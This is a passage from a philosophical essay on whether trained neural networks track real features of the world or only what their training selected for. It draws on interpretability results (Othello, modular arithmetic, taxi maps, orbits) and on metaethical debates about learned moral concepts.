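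They also admit that an animal could specialise if it perceived more dimensions than it had tasks, by devoting one to each. This may be the most important qualification for neural networks, which have many internal variables. A network could recognise cats by carpets in one set of photographs and by litter trays in another, without any concept that tracks cats. Varied training makes this harder, because the network needs a new shortcut for each setting. A bias towards simple functions may also favour one concept that works in all of them, but a large network has room for many shortcuts.

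### Which distinctions survive

Dalla Riva's *Between Interface and Truth* gives a general condition that covers both Hoffman's model and Berke's. It is based on the squared difference between the payoffs of any two states of the world in each task, averaged over the tasks the animal faces. If this average is zero, no task distinguishes the two states, except perhaps tasks so rare that they don't affect the average.

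Suppose an animal uses the same percepts to estimate payoffs in every task. Dalla Riva proves that it can do this without error if and only if any two states that look the same to it have the same payoff in every task. If two ponds look the same to a frog, it has to give them the same estimate, which must be wrong for at least one of them if their payoffs differ. If their payoffs never differ, failing to tell them apart causes no error. Dalla Riva calls perception that meets this condition *ecologically veridical*.

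An animal with too few percepts has to merge some states that its tasks distinguish, and it does best to choose the least harmful merges. For the frogs with two equally common goals, the measure is 12.5 for depths 1 and 6 but 5 for depths 1 and 2. A frog that sees ponds as good, fair or bad merges depths 1 and 6, and its estimates have an average squared error of 1.46, compared with 0.88 for a frog that sees ponds as shallow, medium or deep.

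Adding tasks can create new distinctions but never removes old ones. Even so, in simulations with 11 states and 11 percepts, Dalla Riva found that the number of tasks per generation hardly mattered. How much the tasks distinguished the two most similar states mattered far more. With the family of tasks that distinguished every pair clearly, about 63% of the population ended up with fully accurate perception. With four of the other five families, almost none did.

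Yet the average error was low in every case and, if anything, highest in the most accurate population. If the difference between two states hardly ever matters, an animal that merges them loses almost nothing, and selection is too weak to remove it. A very successful survivor may therefore still miss distinctions that seldom matter. If one cat in 10,000 in the training photographs is outdoors, a network that relies on carpets to identify cats will get only 0.01% of them wrong, so training will do little to correct it.

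The theorem describes the best possible percepts, whatever process produces them, but it doesn't show whether a given process will find them. Dalla Riva proves that natural selection in a very large population approaches the best percepts that mutations can reach from the population's starting point, which may not be the best possible. A similar result for gradient descent would need a separate proof.

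### What a robust agent must know about causes

Conditions can vary even when the goal stays the same. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind studied this case in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). An agent is robust if its regret, the gap between its results and the best possible ones, stays low under many changes in the data distribution. Richens and Everitt proved that any agent that solves a decision task robustly must have learned a causal model of the process that produces its data, regardless of how the agent was trained or built. A causal model represents which things usually occur together and also what would happen if someone intervened.

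An agent's choices can reveal such a model. Suppose the harbour master closes the quay whenever the chance of a flood is above 10%. The barometer usually falls before a flood. If we tell her that a child has been playing with the needle, and she is good at her job, she will ignore the reading. If we tell her that a storm is pushing water into the harbour, she will close the quay. We can infer from these choices that she thinks storms cause floods and barometer needles don't.

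We can also find out her probabilities. Suppose a new flood barrier has a chance *q* of working tonight, and no flood can happen if it works. If the chance of a flood without the barrier is *p*, the chance is now (1 − *q*)*p*. We tell her increasing values of *q* until she decides to open the quay. If that happens at *q* = 0.5, then 0.5*p* = 0.1, so *p* is 0.2. By repeating this with other changes, we could work out how the chance of a flood depends on everything that affects it. Somebody who always chose correctly, whatever we changed, would need the right probabilities. If they made a few bad choices, we would get an approximate model.

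The argument works only if conditions change. A forecaster who always works in one unchanging harbour can rely on the barometer for her whole career, and the guarantee that applies when the source of cases stays the same also holds for her. She also doesn't need to know about anything that makes no difference to her decisions. The carpet network is in the same position, because nobody has ever moved its carpets.

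### What a general agent must know about its environment

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that agents competent at a wide enough range of goals must have an internal model of their environment, even if the environment never changes. For such agents, this refutes the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 proposal that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal model because the world is its own best model.

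The assumed environment has a finite number of states. An agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between states stay the same. The agent sees the whole current state. Its goals are sequences of steps, and some offer alternatives. A maintenance robot, for instance, might have to either repair a machine in a series of steps or find an engineer. For every goal with up to *n* steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times that of the best possible agent.

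Let *P* be the probability that a certain action leads from one state to another. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who knows how the agent acts for each goal can calculate *P* with an error of at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))]

If *P* is 0.5 and the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible one, the error is at most 0.24 for goals with up to 11 steps and 0.07 for goals with up to 101. If the agent succeeds only half as often as the best one, the error for goals with up to 101 steps is still at most 0.1. An agent therefore needs an accurate model to carry out long plans, even if it often fails at them.

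In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals that it can't achieve together. Suppose a robot has to push a sticky door 100 times. It can aim for the door to open either at most *k* times or more than *k* times, and its first action commits it to one of these goals. A competent robot will choose whichever is more likely. If it changes its choice when *k* reaches about 70, the door must open on roughly 70% of pushes. Richens and colleagues use this idea in an algorithm that recovers a model of the whole environment from the agent's choices, without looking inside the agent. They report that their algorithms also recover accurate models from agents that fall well short of the theorem's requirements.

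Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent looks only one step ahead, even perfect choices put no useful limit on the probabilities. To open a door at the first attempt, the agent only needs to know that pushing works better than pulling, not how often either works. More capable agents can also misjudge rare events. If *P* is 0.001, the error for the 90% agent with 101 steps can be nearly 0.005, so the event could be several times as likely as the model suggests, or the model could omit it altogether.

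The theorem also uses "contain" in a weak sense. It shows that we can work out the environment's probabilities from the agent's behaviour, but not that any part of the agent represents them. A table listing the right action for every goal and every history would satisfy the theorem, though nothing in the table would be a learned concept. Only experiments on particular networks can show whether those networks have learned concepts.

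The result also assumes that the agent sees everything, so it doesn't address whether an agent tracks something hidden or only the signs of it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) covers robust decisions under uncertainty and calls its results "selection theorems", a good name for proofs about what anything that passes a demanding test must be like.

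### Does this help the realist?

What a survivor has to track depends on the range of tasks and conditions in which failures are eliminated. A frog that uses ponds only to lay eggs needs to know which ponds are good for eggs, but if it also hides from herons there, it needs to know something about depth. A harbour master who has to predict floods even when the barometer is broken needs to know what causes them. To find out whether a network tracks cats, we should ask whether it would have failed its tests if it had tracked something else.

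I think this refines the selectionist's explanation more than it vindicates the realist. If training included cats in gardens and dogs on sofas, networks that relied on carpets would have made errors, which gives us a selectionist explanation of why the surviving network tracks cats. The realist is right that tracking cats then makes the network succeed in a new garden, just as the moon makes formula 37 work. But the network may track cats only as far as the tests required, as a selectionist would expect.

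Wider testing has a limit for van Fraassen's original question that it doesn't have for cats. No task whose payoff depends on what we can observe could distinguish the versions of Newton's theory that differ only in the solar system's absolute velocity. By Dalla Riva's measure, the difference between them is therefore zero, and selection will never favour the true one however many tests we add.

Realists can fairly reply that few of the rivals scientists have actually considered are equivalent in this way. For example, once Galileo could observe the phases of Venus and not just the planets' positions, Ptolemy's system no longer did as well as Copernicus's.

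## What has been found inside networks that predict well?

Researchers looking for concepts inside trained networks have learned most from small networks that deal with board games, arithmetic, taxi routes and orbits, where the researchers know exactly what there is to track.

### A board the network never saw

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data listed the squares played but not the rules, the colours or the layout of the board. After training, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorisation can't explain this, because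 a network trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves did almost as well (0.02%).

A selectionist could say that training removed whatever produced illegal moves, perhaps leaving many rules of thumb about which squares tend to follow which. Li and colleagues used *probes* to test whether the network also represented the state of the board. A probe is a small separate model that learns to predict some property, here the contents of a square, from the activity inside a network whose weights stay fixed. A linear probe, which can only compute a weighted sum of the network's internal values, was wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than on an untrained network (27%). A slightly more complicated, nonlinear probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time, compared with about 25% on an untrained network.

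Partway through the network's computation, Li and colleagues then changed its activity until the probe's output differed in a single square, for example from white to black, and let the network finish. If its predictions depended on the board, they should now fit the altered position. On average, the predicted moves contained 0.12 errors for the altered position, compared with 2.68 when the activity was left alone. For positions that no legal game could reach, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. The second result is more impressive because training can't have rewarded rules of thumb for positions that never occur. It also fits the definition of tracking, since the network kept responding to the board when the moves that usually lead to such a board were missing.

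*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that the nonlinear probe may be powerful enough to work out the flips itself, since the moves determine the board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed this worry by finding that a linear probe works after all if it labels discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. They could also control the network's moves by adding simple vectors to its activity. The "mine" and "yours" labels make sense because the same rule applies to both players, so a network that predicts moves for each player in turn needs the rule only once if it represents discs relative to whoever moves next.

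Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, checked how much of this success the moves alone could explain. A simple model based on who had placed each disc, without any flips, got 81% of squares right under the "mine" and "yours" labels, compared with 99% for the linear probe. Under the black and white labels, the simple model got 80% and the linear probe only 74%, so that probe gave no evidence that the network represented the board.

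A network may also use the same internal representation of the board for more than one game. *MetaOthello* (2026) describes networks trained on variants of Othello with different rules. Vectors that alter this representation in the classic game altered it nearly as well in a variant, even when the two games' vectors were only moderately similar.

### Why reading is not using

A probe can find a property that the network itself never uses, just as anyone with a list of people's heights and weights could work out their body mass index even if the person who keeps the list never does.

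Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, trained a network to predict a pendulum's next state from its current one. A linear probe could read the pendulum's energy from the network's activity almost perfectly, with an R² of 1.00, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. They then replaced the energy value in the network's activity with the value from a different state of the pendulum. If the network had used the energy, its prediction should have shifted accordingly, but the correlation between the change in energy and the change in prediction was −0.01.

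They also trained a new output to predict how far the pendulum would swing, using the same internal activity. Replacing the energy value now changed the answer as expected, with a correlation of 0.97. Liao and Cao conclude that the training objective determines whether a network uses a quantity. But the original network's weights stayed fixed, so the experiment shows only that the new output used the energy. Their results for waves are better evidence. Energy was barely readable in a network trained to predict a wave's next state (R² of 0.13), but almost perfectly readable in one trained on the energy itself (0.99).

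An intervention can also miss something the network uses. If a network stores the energy in several places, replacing one copy may have no effect because the others remain. Liao and Cao got the same result when they replaced up to 16 directions at once, which makes this explanation less likely for the pendulum. The Othello network builds up its representation of the board over several layers and uses it along the way. Changing one layer has some effect, but *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) explains that controlling the representation may require changes to several.

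A probe may find the right property in a network that doesn't use it, and this matters most when conditions change. Liao and Cao compared 12 networks on a task that offered a misleading shortcut. A probe could read the right property perfectly in all of them, but six relied on the shortcut and got only 14% of out-of-distribution cases right, while the other six got them all right. A measure based on interventions separated the two groups and had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy.

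Garg found that several well-known results about language models also need re-examining. Probes can read the locations of places from Llama-2's response to their names, but the spelling of the names alone predicts location with an R² of 0.61 worldwide. The probes still recover 63% to 77% of what spelling leaves unexplained. For places within New York City, spelling gives an R² of 0.33 and the published probes 0.22 to 0.36, so the probes provide no evidence of a map of the city. Probes that separate true statements from false ones hold up better. Trained on comparisons between numbers and tested on Spanish–English translations, they got 97% right, while a model that used only the wording was at chance.

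### A clock with 113 hours

Interventions show that a network uses a property, and sometimes researchers can also work out how it does so. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues recovered nearly the whole algorithm of a small transformer that adds numbers modulo 113, where counting returns to 0 after 112. The transformer was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

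Like the networks that Ding and colleagues studied, it represents numbers as points on circles, and it adds their angles. On an ordinary clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 at 150. Together they make 420 degrees, one full turn plus 60, which is 2 o'clock. The network represents an angle by its sine and cosine, and combines two angles with the identity

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

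To add *a* and *b*, the network gives each possible answer *c* a score based on cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), where *k* is different for each circle. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when *c* is right, but on any one circle the closest wrong answer scores 0.998. The network adds the scores from five circles, which widens the gap because a wrong answer that scores near 1 on one circle usually scores much lower on another.

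Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by removing parts of the calculation. Removing any of the five circles made the network much worse, while removing everything else made it slightly better. This test is stricter than comparing outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same answers as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match too.

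This is probably the clearest case of a network learning the structure of its task, but it also shows that removing errors wasn't enough. Early in training, the network memorised the sums it saw, making no mistakes on them but failing on nearly all the others. It took thousands more steps to get the others right. By then it had no training mistakes left to remove, but training also penalised large weights, and this penalty favoured the circles over memorised answers. The task is also unusually favourable to the realist, because nothing in dial arithmetic accompanies the right answer in the training sums and then disappears in the rest.

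### Taxis in Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route gave a start, a destination and a list of turns, such as north or south-west. Some networks learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes with random changes to allow for traffic, and some from random routes. All of them almost always predicted a legal turn, and the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path 97% of the time.

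Legal turns are weak evidence of a map, as Vafa and colleagues showed with a simple game. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the columns are full. A program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in over 99% of positions.

They therefore devised a stricter test. If two routes to the same destination have reached the same intersection, the same turns should be possible from there, so a network with a good map should allow the same continuations for both. They also forced some taxis to make detours.

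| Training routes | Position readable by a probe | Same-intersection score | Valid routes with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 8% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 3% |
| Random | 99% | 0.50 | 100% |

Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a map from the random-route network's journeys. It contained streets that pointed in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. When they added mistakes to journeys from the true map at the same rate as the network made them, the map reconstructed from those journeys was much closer to the truth. They concluded that the networks were "very far from recovering the true street map".

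Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, have since overturned this conclusion for the network trained on random routes. Their probes identified 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. When they changed the network's internal position to an intersection next to the destination, it chose the move that led from that intersection to the destination. This worked at least once for 99.3% of the intersections they could test. To look for streets, they inserted an intersection, supplied a move and checked which intersections became more active. The correct one ranked first for 77% of streets and in the top five for 93%.

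The network's mistakes came from how it used this map. Its signals for thousands of intersections overlap, and the signal for the taxi's current position weakens late in a long journey if the destination is still far away. The signal for another intersection can then become stronger, and the network outputs a turn that would be legal there. Training journeys began about nine moves from their destinations, while those in Vafa's test began a median of 32 moves away. Removing the interference cut the probability of an illegal move by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure. The network had the right position for both routes in all 146 pairs of routes to the same intersection, including 94 pairs that failed the stricter test.

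So a behavioural test can be wrong about whether a network has a concept, whether the network passes or fails. But Beckmann and colleagues' explanation covers the network that was already the best of the three. The networks trained on shortest routes remain good evidence against tracking. They produced hardly any valid routes once one turn in ten was a detour, although a probe could usually read the taxi's position from them. A taxi on a shortest route never takes a wrong turn, so training never penalised these networks for losing track of the position after one.

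Beckmann and colleagues also found that intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar signals. Many mix-ups are therefore harmless, because a turn legal at the wrong intersection is also legal at the right one. Dalla Riva's theorem would lead us to expect this. The training objective also matters. According to *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), a transformer trained with a different objective produced journeys that implied a map closer to the real one.

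### Planets without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict a planet's position from the ellipse it follows around the sun. Isaac Newton explained the ellipse by a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. The model predicted orbits in new systems with an R² above 0.9999, and the researchers wanted to know whether it had learned Newton's force law.

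They trained the network further on examples of the force and looked for the formula that best fitted its outputs. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*)), where *m* is one of the masses. Only two of the five included distance. When they gave a model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same method recovered Newton's law every time.

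The test was probably harsher than it looks. Newton's formula requires the planet's mass, but a planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, just as heavy and light stones fall alike. The network could therefore learn little about mass from the positions. This doesn't explain why distance was missing, though, because the network had plenty of information about distance.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found another reason. Vafa's network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with no indication of which symbols stood for neighbouring places. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and added noise during training to make the predictions more stable. They then varied how many past positions the network could use.

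With 100 past positions as input, a linear probe could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, it read the force better (0.999) than the ellipse. Two positions are enough to calculate the next one from the force, but a longer stretch of the orbit makes it easier to fit an ellipse.

The Keplerian network also predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting a long stretch of the orbit is less sensitive to noise. Selection for accurate prediction would therefore have favored the network that encoded ellipses over the one that encoded the force. This is a strong example for van Fraassen, since the more successful network had captured an observable regularity without the law behind it. Liu and colleagues expect the Newtonian network to do better on unfamiliar kinds of motion, but they didn't test this.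 They also used only probes. The force depends only on the planet's position, so, as with the pendulum, it could be readable from a network that doesn't use it.

Vafa and colleagues tested Othello networks in a similar way, by training them further on new tasks. When the task was to output the whole board, the networks often made mistakes, but their boards allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true ones. On other new tasks, the networks also tended to give similar answers for boards that allowed the same moves. This doesn't refute the earlier experiments, in which changing the board represented inside a network changed the moves it predicted. But a network can use a board to choose legal moves without relying on it when it learns something else.

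### What is the map a map of?

Even when a network uses an internal map, the match between map and world doesn't settle what the map represents. Ten people lined up by height match ten houses along a street, ten consecutive birthdays and any other ordered set of ten. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that such matches are too common to count as representation on their own, and that a match counts only if the system exploits it in a way that explains its success at some task.

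Williams points out that a network's activity may match one thing only because it matches another. For example, language models respond to words for similar colours with similar patterns of activity. These patterns might represent the colours, or only how people use the words, which itself reflects what the colours look like. Changing the activity could show that a model uses the pattern, but not whether the pattern represents the colours or the use of the words.

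The taxi network raises the same difficulty. Beckmann and colleagues say that its map both matches Manhattan and helps the network navigate, which meets the conditions philosophers have proposed for representation. But the network received only symbols, and its map matches the rules for which symbols can follow which as well as it matches the streets. We have a reason to say that the map represents streets if the task is to get a taxi to its destination, but if the task is to predict the next symbol, it would be enough to say that the map represents the rules. Either way, the network has learned more than a list of common turns.

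### Do separately trained networks agree?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues measured how similarly two networks represent the same items by comparing nearest neighbours. For each item, we can list the ten others that one network represents most similarly to it, do the same for the other network, and count how many appear on both lists. They found that better language models agreed more with image networks, even though the language models had seen only text.

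Huh and colleagues explained the convergence of networks' representations by three selective pressures. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. Larger networks are more likely to find a representation that works well, and a bias towards simplicity narrows the options further. Huh and colleagues inferred that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

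The pressures are plausible, and the first is van Fraassen's elimination applied to representations. But networks that learn from photographs and captions are all shaped by human choices as well as by reality. People pointed the cameras, chose which pictures to keep and described what interested them. Satellite images and medical scans would make the data more varied, but people also chose and built the instruments that produce them.

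The measured agreement is also modest. Huh and colleagues' highest score between language and image networks was about 0.16, where 1 would mean identical neighbours. They left open whether this was a lot or a little. With ten neighbours from a collection of 1,000, chance would give about 0.01. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Fabian Gröger and colleagues found that some measures of similarity rise with the size of the networks even without real agreement. After they corrected for this, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared, but the agreement about near neighbours remained.

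Rishi Jha and colleagues reported stronger agreement between text models in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025). They trained a system to translate one model's internal representation of a text into another's, without giving it any text represented in both. The translations were often very close to the second model's own representations, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.92. This agreement is hard to attribute to chance, but the models had all learned from human writing, so shared data could explain it as well as a shared world could.

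The taxi and orbit experiments show that networks can represent the same world differently. All the taxi networks learned from the same streets, but only the one trained on random routes could handle frequent detours. Liu's networks learned from the same kind of simulated orbits, and the number of past positions they could use determined whether the ellipse or the force was easier to read from them. Even for dial arithmetic, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that small changes to a network's settings could lead it to learn a different algorithm, which uses the midpoint between two numbers on the circle instead of adding their angles.

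Researchers could separate the two explanations by training networks on collections of pictures that show the same animals but have different incidental patterns. In one collection, most cats might be on carpets and most dogs on grass, with enough exceptions for a network to learn the difference. In another, most cats would be on grass and most dogs on carpets. They would train several networks on each collection and compare them all on new pictures in which animals and backgrounds vary independently.

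If shared data explain the agreement, networks trained on the same collection should agree much more than networks trained on different ones, however large the networks get. If the networks are converging on features of the animals themselves, this difference should shrink as they improve. The researchers should also put a small mark on the cat pictures in both collections and leave it off the new pictures. Networks that had all learned to rely on the mark would agree with one another but be wrong about the cats. The researchers would also have to intervene on the networks to confirm that they use whatever they agree on, since the same property could be readable in all of them without any of them using it.

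## What does the selectionist account imply for learned moral concepts?

Researchers could compare the Othello network's concepts with a real board and the taxi network's with a map of Manhattan. Nobody can do this for a network that sorts actions into wrong and permissible, because people disagree about which actions are wrong, and some philosophers doubt that there are any moral facts. Yet language models use the word "wrong" much as people do. They learned this from people's writing and from which answers people preferred, so training directly rewards agreement with people, whatever the moral facts are.

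### From a moral fact to the loss

Suppose it is a fact that setting fire to a cat for fun is wrong. A woman sees some children do it and judges that it is wrong. She writes about it online, and a developer includes her post in the training data for a language model. The loss measures how well the model predicts her words. Gradient descent would change the weights in the same way if she had written those words without believing them, or had believed them and been mistaken.

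Developers usually train the model further on human ratings. People choose the better of two answers, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second network scores highly. Much as in the earlier training on text, a moral fact, if there is one, may affect a person's judgement, but it can affect the weights only through what that person then writes or chooses.

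A learned concept can respond to something related to the moral fact instead of the fact itself. It might respond to words like "cruel" and "torture", in which case it would miss cruelty described in clinical language. It might respond to what people condemn in public, which isn't always what they condemn in private. Or it might respond to what people sincerely judge to be wrong, which would not include slavery in a society that accepts it.

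A language model that predicts both a slave trader's letters and an abolitionist's pamphlets has to represent what each writer would call wrong. A further concept of what is really wrong lowers the loss only if it helps predict what somebody wrote.

Experimenters can look for the first two failures much as they would look for a carpet detector, by describing cruelty in neutral words or by comparing the model's answers with anonymous surveys. To find the third, they would need to know the moral facts, and also whether human judgement responds to those facts at all, which is an older dispute.

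### The burning cat and the proton

The example of the burning cat comes from Gilbert Harman's *Ethics and Observation* (1977), which compares it with an observation in physics. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." To explain why he thought this, we can reasonably assume that a proton caused the trail. To explain why somebody thinks the children are doing wrong, we need to refer to the children, the cat and the observer's moral upbringing, but we don't seem to need to assume that burning the cat really is wrong.

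Harman considered the possibility that the children burn the cat *because* it is wrong, so the wrongness would seem to influence what the observer sees. He answered that the children's belief that it is wrong would explain their behaviour just as well. He also compared ethics with mathematics. Nobody can see the number 12, but physicists need numbers to explain what they do see, and he thought moral facts lacked even this indirect support. A lecture handout from Harvard (2022) concludes that Harman must be claiming that moral facts aren't needed to explain any non-moral fact, since a moral fact that explained something other than a moral judgement would also meet his challenge.

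Schechter, in *Explanatory Challenges in Metaethics*, points out that Harman's challenge depends on something like the converse of inference to the best explanation, namely that we lose our justification for believing in things that explain none of our evidence. Van Fraassen would not accept Harman's contrast between ethics and physics, since he was agnostic about protons.

Nicholas Sturgeon replied that moral facts do explain things. His test, quoted in an MIT OpenCourseWare handout (2009), is whether the thing we want to explain would still have happened if the moral assumption had been false. If Hitler had not been morally depraved, he would not have ordered the extermination of the Jews, so his depravity seems relevant. The wrongness of what the children did to the cat passes the same test. For the act not to have been wrong, they would have had to do something else, such as pouring water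 on the cat, and then the observer would not have judged it wrong. Pomona College's *Reply to Harman* (2021) also covers Sturgeon's point that false theories mislead observers in science too. If the physicist's theory were false, we would explain his thought about the proton by his training alone, so the contrast with ethics may depend on assuming that our physics is roughly right and our moral views are not.

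Schechter objects that Hitler's racism, paranoia and megalomania explain what he did, and that calling him depraved adds nothing to that explanation. To answer Harman, it seems a realist has to show that we can't explain the facts equally well without the moral term. Sturgeon's test can't show this, because a property can pass the test just by always accompanying the real cause.

A photographer can separate cats from carpets by taking a picture of a cat on grass. But nobody can produce a second case of burning a cat that is exactly like the first except that it is not wrong. So no training set could separate a concept that tracks wrongness from one that tracks all the ordinary facts that make actions wrong. The second concept would be good enough for practical purposes, but it is hard to know which facts those are, and people who disagree about ethics disagree about them.

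Harman's argument applies easily to a language model. We can use the model's training text and weights to explain why it calls an act wrong, without assuming that the act is wrong. But we do need to mention people's moral judgements, since they explain why the text contains what it does. The model's success is therefore good evidence of what people think is wrong, and it is evidence of moral facts only if people's judgements are.

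### What would evolution have selected?

Street (2006) argued in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* that natural selection has strongly influenced what we value. She thought that we inherit basic tendencies, such as feeling that a child's cry calls for help, rather than opinions about ethics. These tendencies affect the judgements we reach when we reflect. If we had evolved like lions, males might feel called upon to kill offspring that weren't theirs, and our considered views about infanticide would probably be different too.

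Street argues against realists who think that some truths about value hold independently of all our attitudes. They have to explain how those truths are related to the evolution of our judgements. If there is no relation, trusting our judgements is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We might arrive, but only by an extraordinary coincidence. Reflection doesn't help much, because we can only test our value judgements against other value judgements, which selection also shaped.

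The realist can say instead that our ancestors survived because they could recognise truths about value. Street calls this the tracking account. She compares it with the adaptive link account, in which a judgement spreads because it leads to useful behaviour. Parents who thought they should care for their children tended to do so, and therefore had more surviving descendants, whether or not the judgement was true. This explanation has the same form as van Fraassen's account of why the mouse runs from the cat, but it explains a judgement rather than a reflex.

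Street prefers the adaptive link account for three reasons. It doesn't need independent truths about value, it makes clear why our moral judgements were useful, and it explains why we have these judgements instead of others. It also explains judgements we come to reject, such as that we should treat outsiders worse than members of our own group. The tracking account explains judgements by their truth, so it can hardly explain this one. Street accepts that animals evolved to notice fires and predators, because a fire burns animals that ignore it, but she can't see how ignoring an independent moral truth would harm an animal. Artiga (2015) defends the tracking account in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* and argues that the three main objections to it are flawed.

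Other realists look for a third factor connected to both our judgements and the truth. Enoch (2010) proposed an evolutionary explanation of this kind in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*. In a simple version, selection led our ancestors to think that whatever helped them survive was good. If survival usually is good, their beliefs were usually right, even though nobody had to perceive that survival was good.

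In *Darwin and Moral Realism*, Skarsaune uses pleasure and pain instead of survival. Evolution made our ancestors enjoy things that helped them reproduce, such as nourishing food, and people tend to value what they enjoy. If pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it, evolution both made these things good for us and made us value them. If pleasure isn't usually good or pain isn't usually bad, many of our beliefs about value are false anyway, and Skarsaune thinks this implication of realism is no objection to it.

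Both replies assume a truth about value in order to explain how we know such truths. Schechter thinks this is allowed, because Street's challenge is to explain why our judgements are reliable, not to prove that they are. He also thinks the challenge doesn't depend on evolution, because realists who believe in moral facts that cause nothing would have to explain our reliability anyway. The explanation the replies give is limited. Skarsaune admits that evolution may have misled us in areas that have less to do with pleasure and pain, and treating outsiders badly could well be one of them.

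### Which steps carry over to training?

Street admits that her first premise involves some speculation about our ancestors. The equivalent premise about a network requires much less, because developers choose the loss. Training also affects the network's moral judgements more directly than evolution affected ours, since gradient descent adjusts the weights that produce them.

Street's choice between tracking and adaptive links does not apply as neatly to trained networks. Parents who cared for their children left descendants whether or not their ethical views matched other people's views or any moral fact. Training, by contrast, compares the network's outputs with human moral judgements, or at least with the words and ratings that express them. If the outputs match people's judgements about new and varied cases, the network may well be tracking human judgement, and the match is no coincidence.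 Street's argument then applies to the earlier link between moral truth and human judgement.

The third-factor replies help the network only indirectly. In Skarsaune's explanation, a creature's enjoyment of food makes the food good for it, but training a network to call something good doesn't make that thing good for anybody. A realist can say the network inherits whatever reliability people have, but this is less reassuring for questions unlike any people have considered.

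Street herself concludes that truths about value depend on our attitudes. This would shorten the chain, since the ratings would come from the same attitudes that settle what is right, but it would not close the gap completely. On one view that Street counts as antirealist, a person's reasons depend on what that person would judge in *reflective equilibrium*, after making their judgements consistent with one another. Raters usually report what they think at the time, so a network could agree with every rating and still be wrong by this standard.

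### Raters who make mistakes

Suppose a large group of people rate actions as wrong or permissible, and there is a right answer in each case. Every rater makes a mistake 20% of the time, independently of the other raters and of what the case is about. A rule that always gives the right answer will agree with 80% of the ratings, and no other rule can be expected to agree with more. With enough ratings, a network that minimises its loss will therefore learn the right rule. It will seem to be wrong a fifth of the time because it will disagree with the ratings that are mistaken.

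Selection for agreement with people's judgments can thus produce a concept more accurate than any one person's judgment. This is the best case for a learned moral concept, and it depends on people's mistakes being independent of one another.

Now suppose that one case in ten involves wronging a foreigner, and that raters call these actions permissible 70% of the time. They still make mistakes in 20% of the other cases. The two rules below differ only in how they classify actions that wrong foreigners.

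| Rule | Agreement with the ratings | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Calls every wrong action wrong | 75% | 100% |
| Makes an exception for foreigners | 79% | 90% |

The second rule now has the lower loss, and collecting more ratings per case increases its advantage. If five people rate each case and the developer keeps the majority's answer, the labels for ordinary cases improve from 80% to 94% correct, but the labels for actions that wrong foreigners fall from 30% to 16% correct. If only 40% of raters had shared the bias, the best yes-or-no rule would have been the right one, because the majority would still have been correct.

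The ratings can't reveal the bias, because they could look exactly the same if these actions really were permissible and most raters saw this. The same people may write elsewhere that nationality makes no moral difference, which might help by showing that two of their judgements conflict, but it wouldn't show which one is wrong. A developer who corrects the ratings and keeps the general principle is relying on her own moral judgement, as Street said anyone who reflects on ethics must.

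### Realists who welcome selection

Some moral realists accept all of this, because they think moral facts are natural facts, which can have effects. If wrongness consisted in frustrating people's preferences, for example, it would be easy to see how it could influence what people say. Schechter notes that such a view answers Harman easily, since we already need preferences to explain other things.

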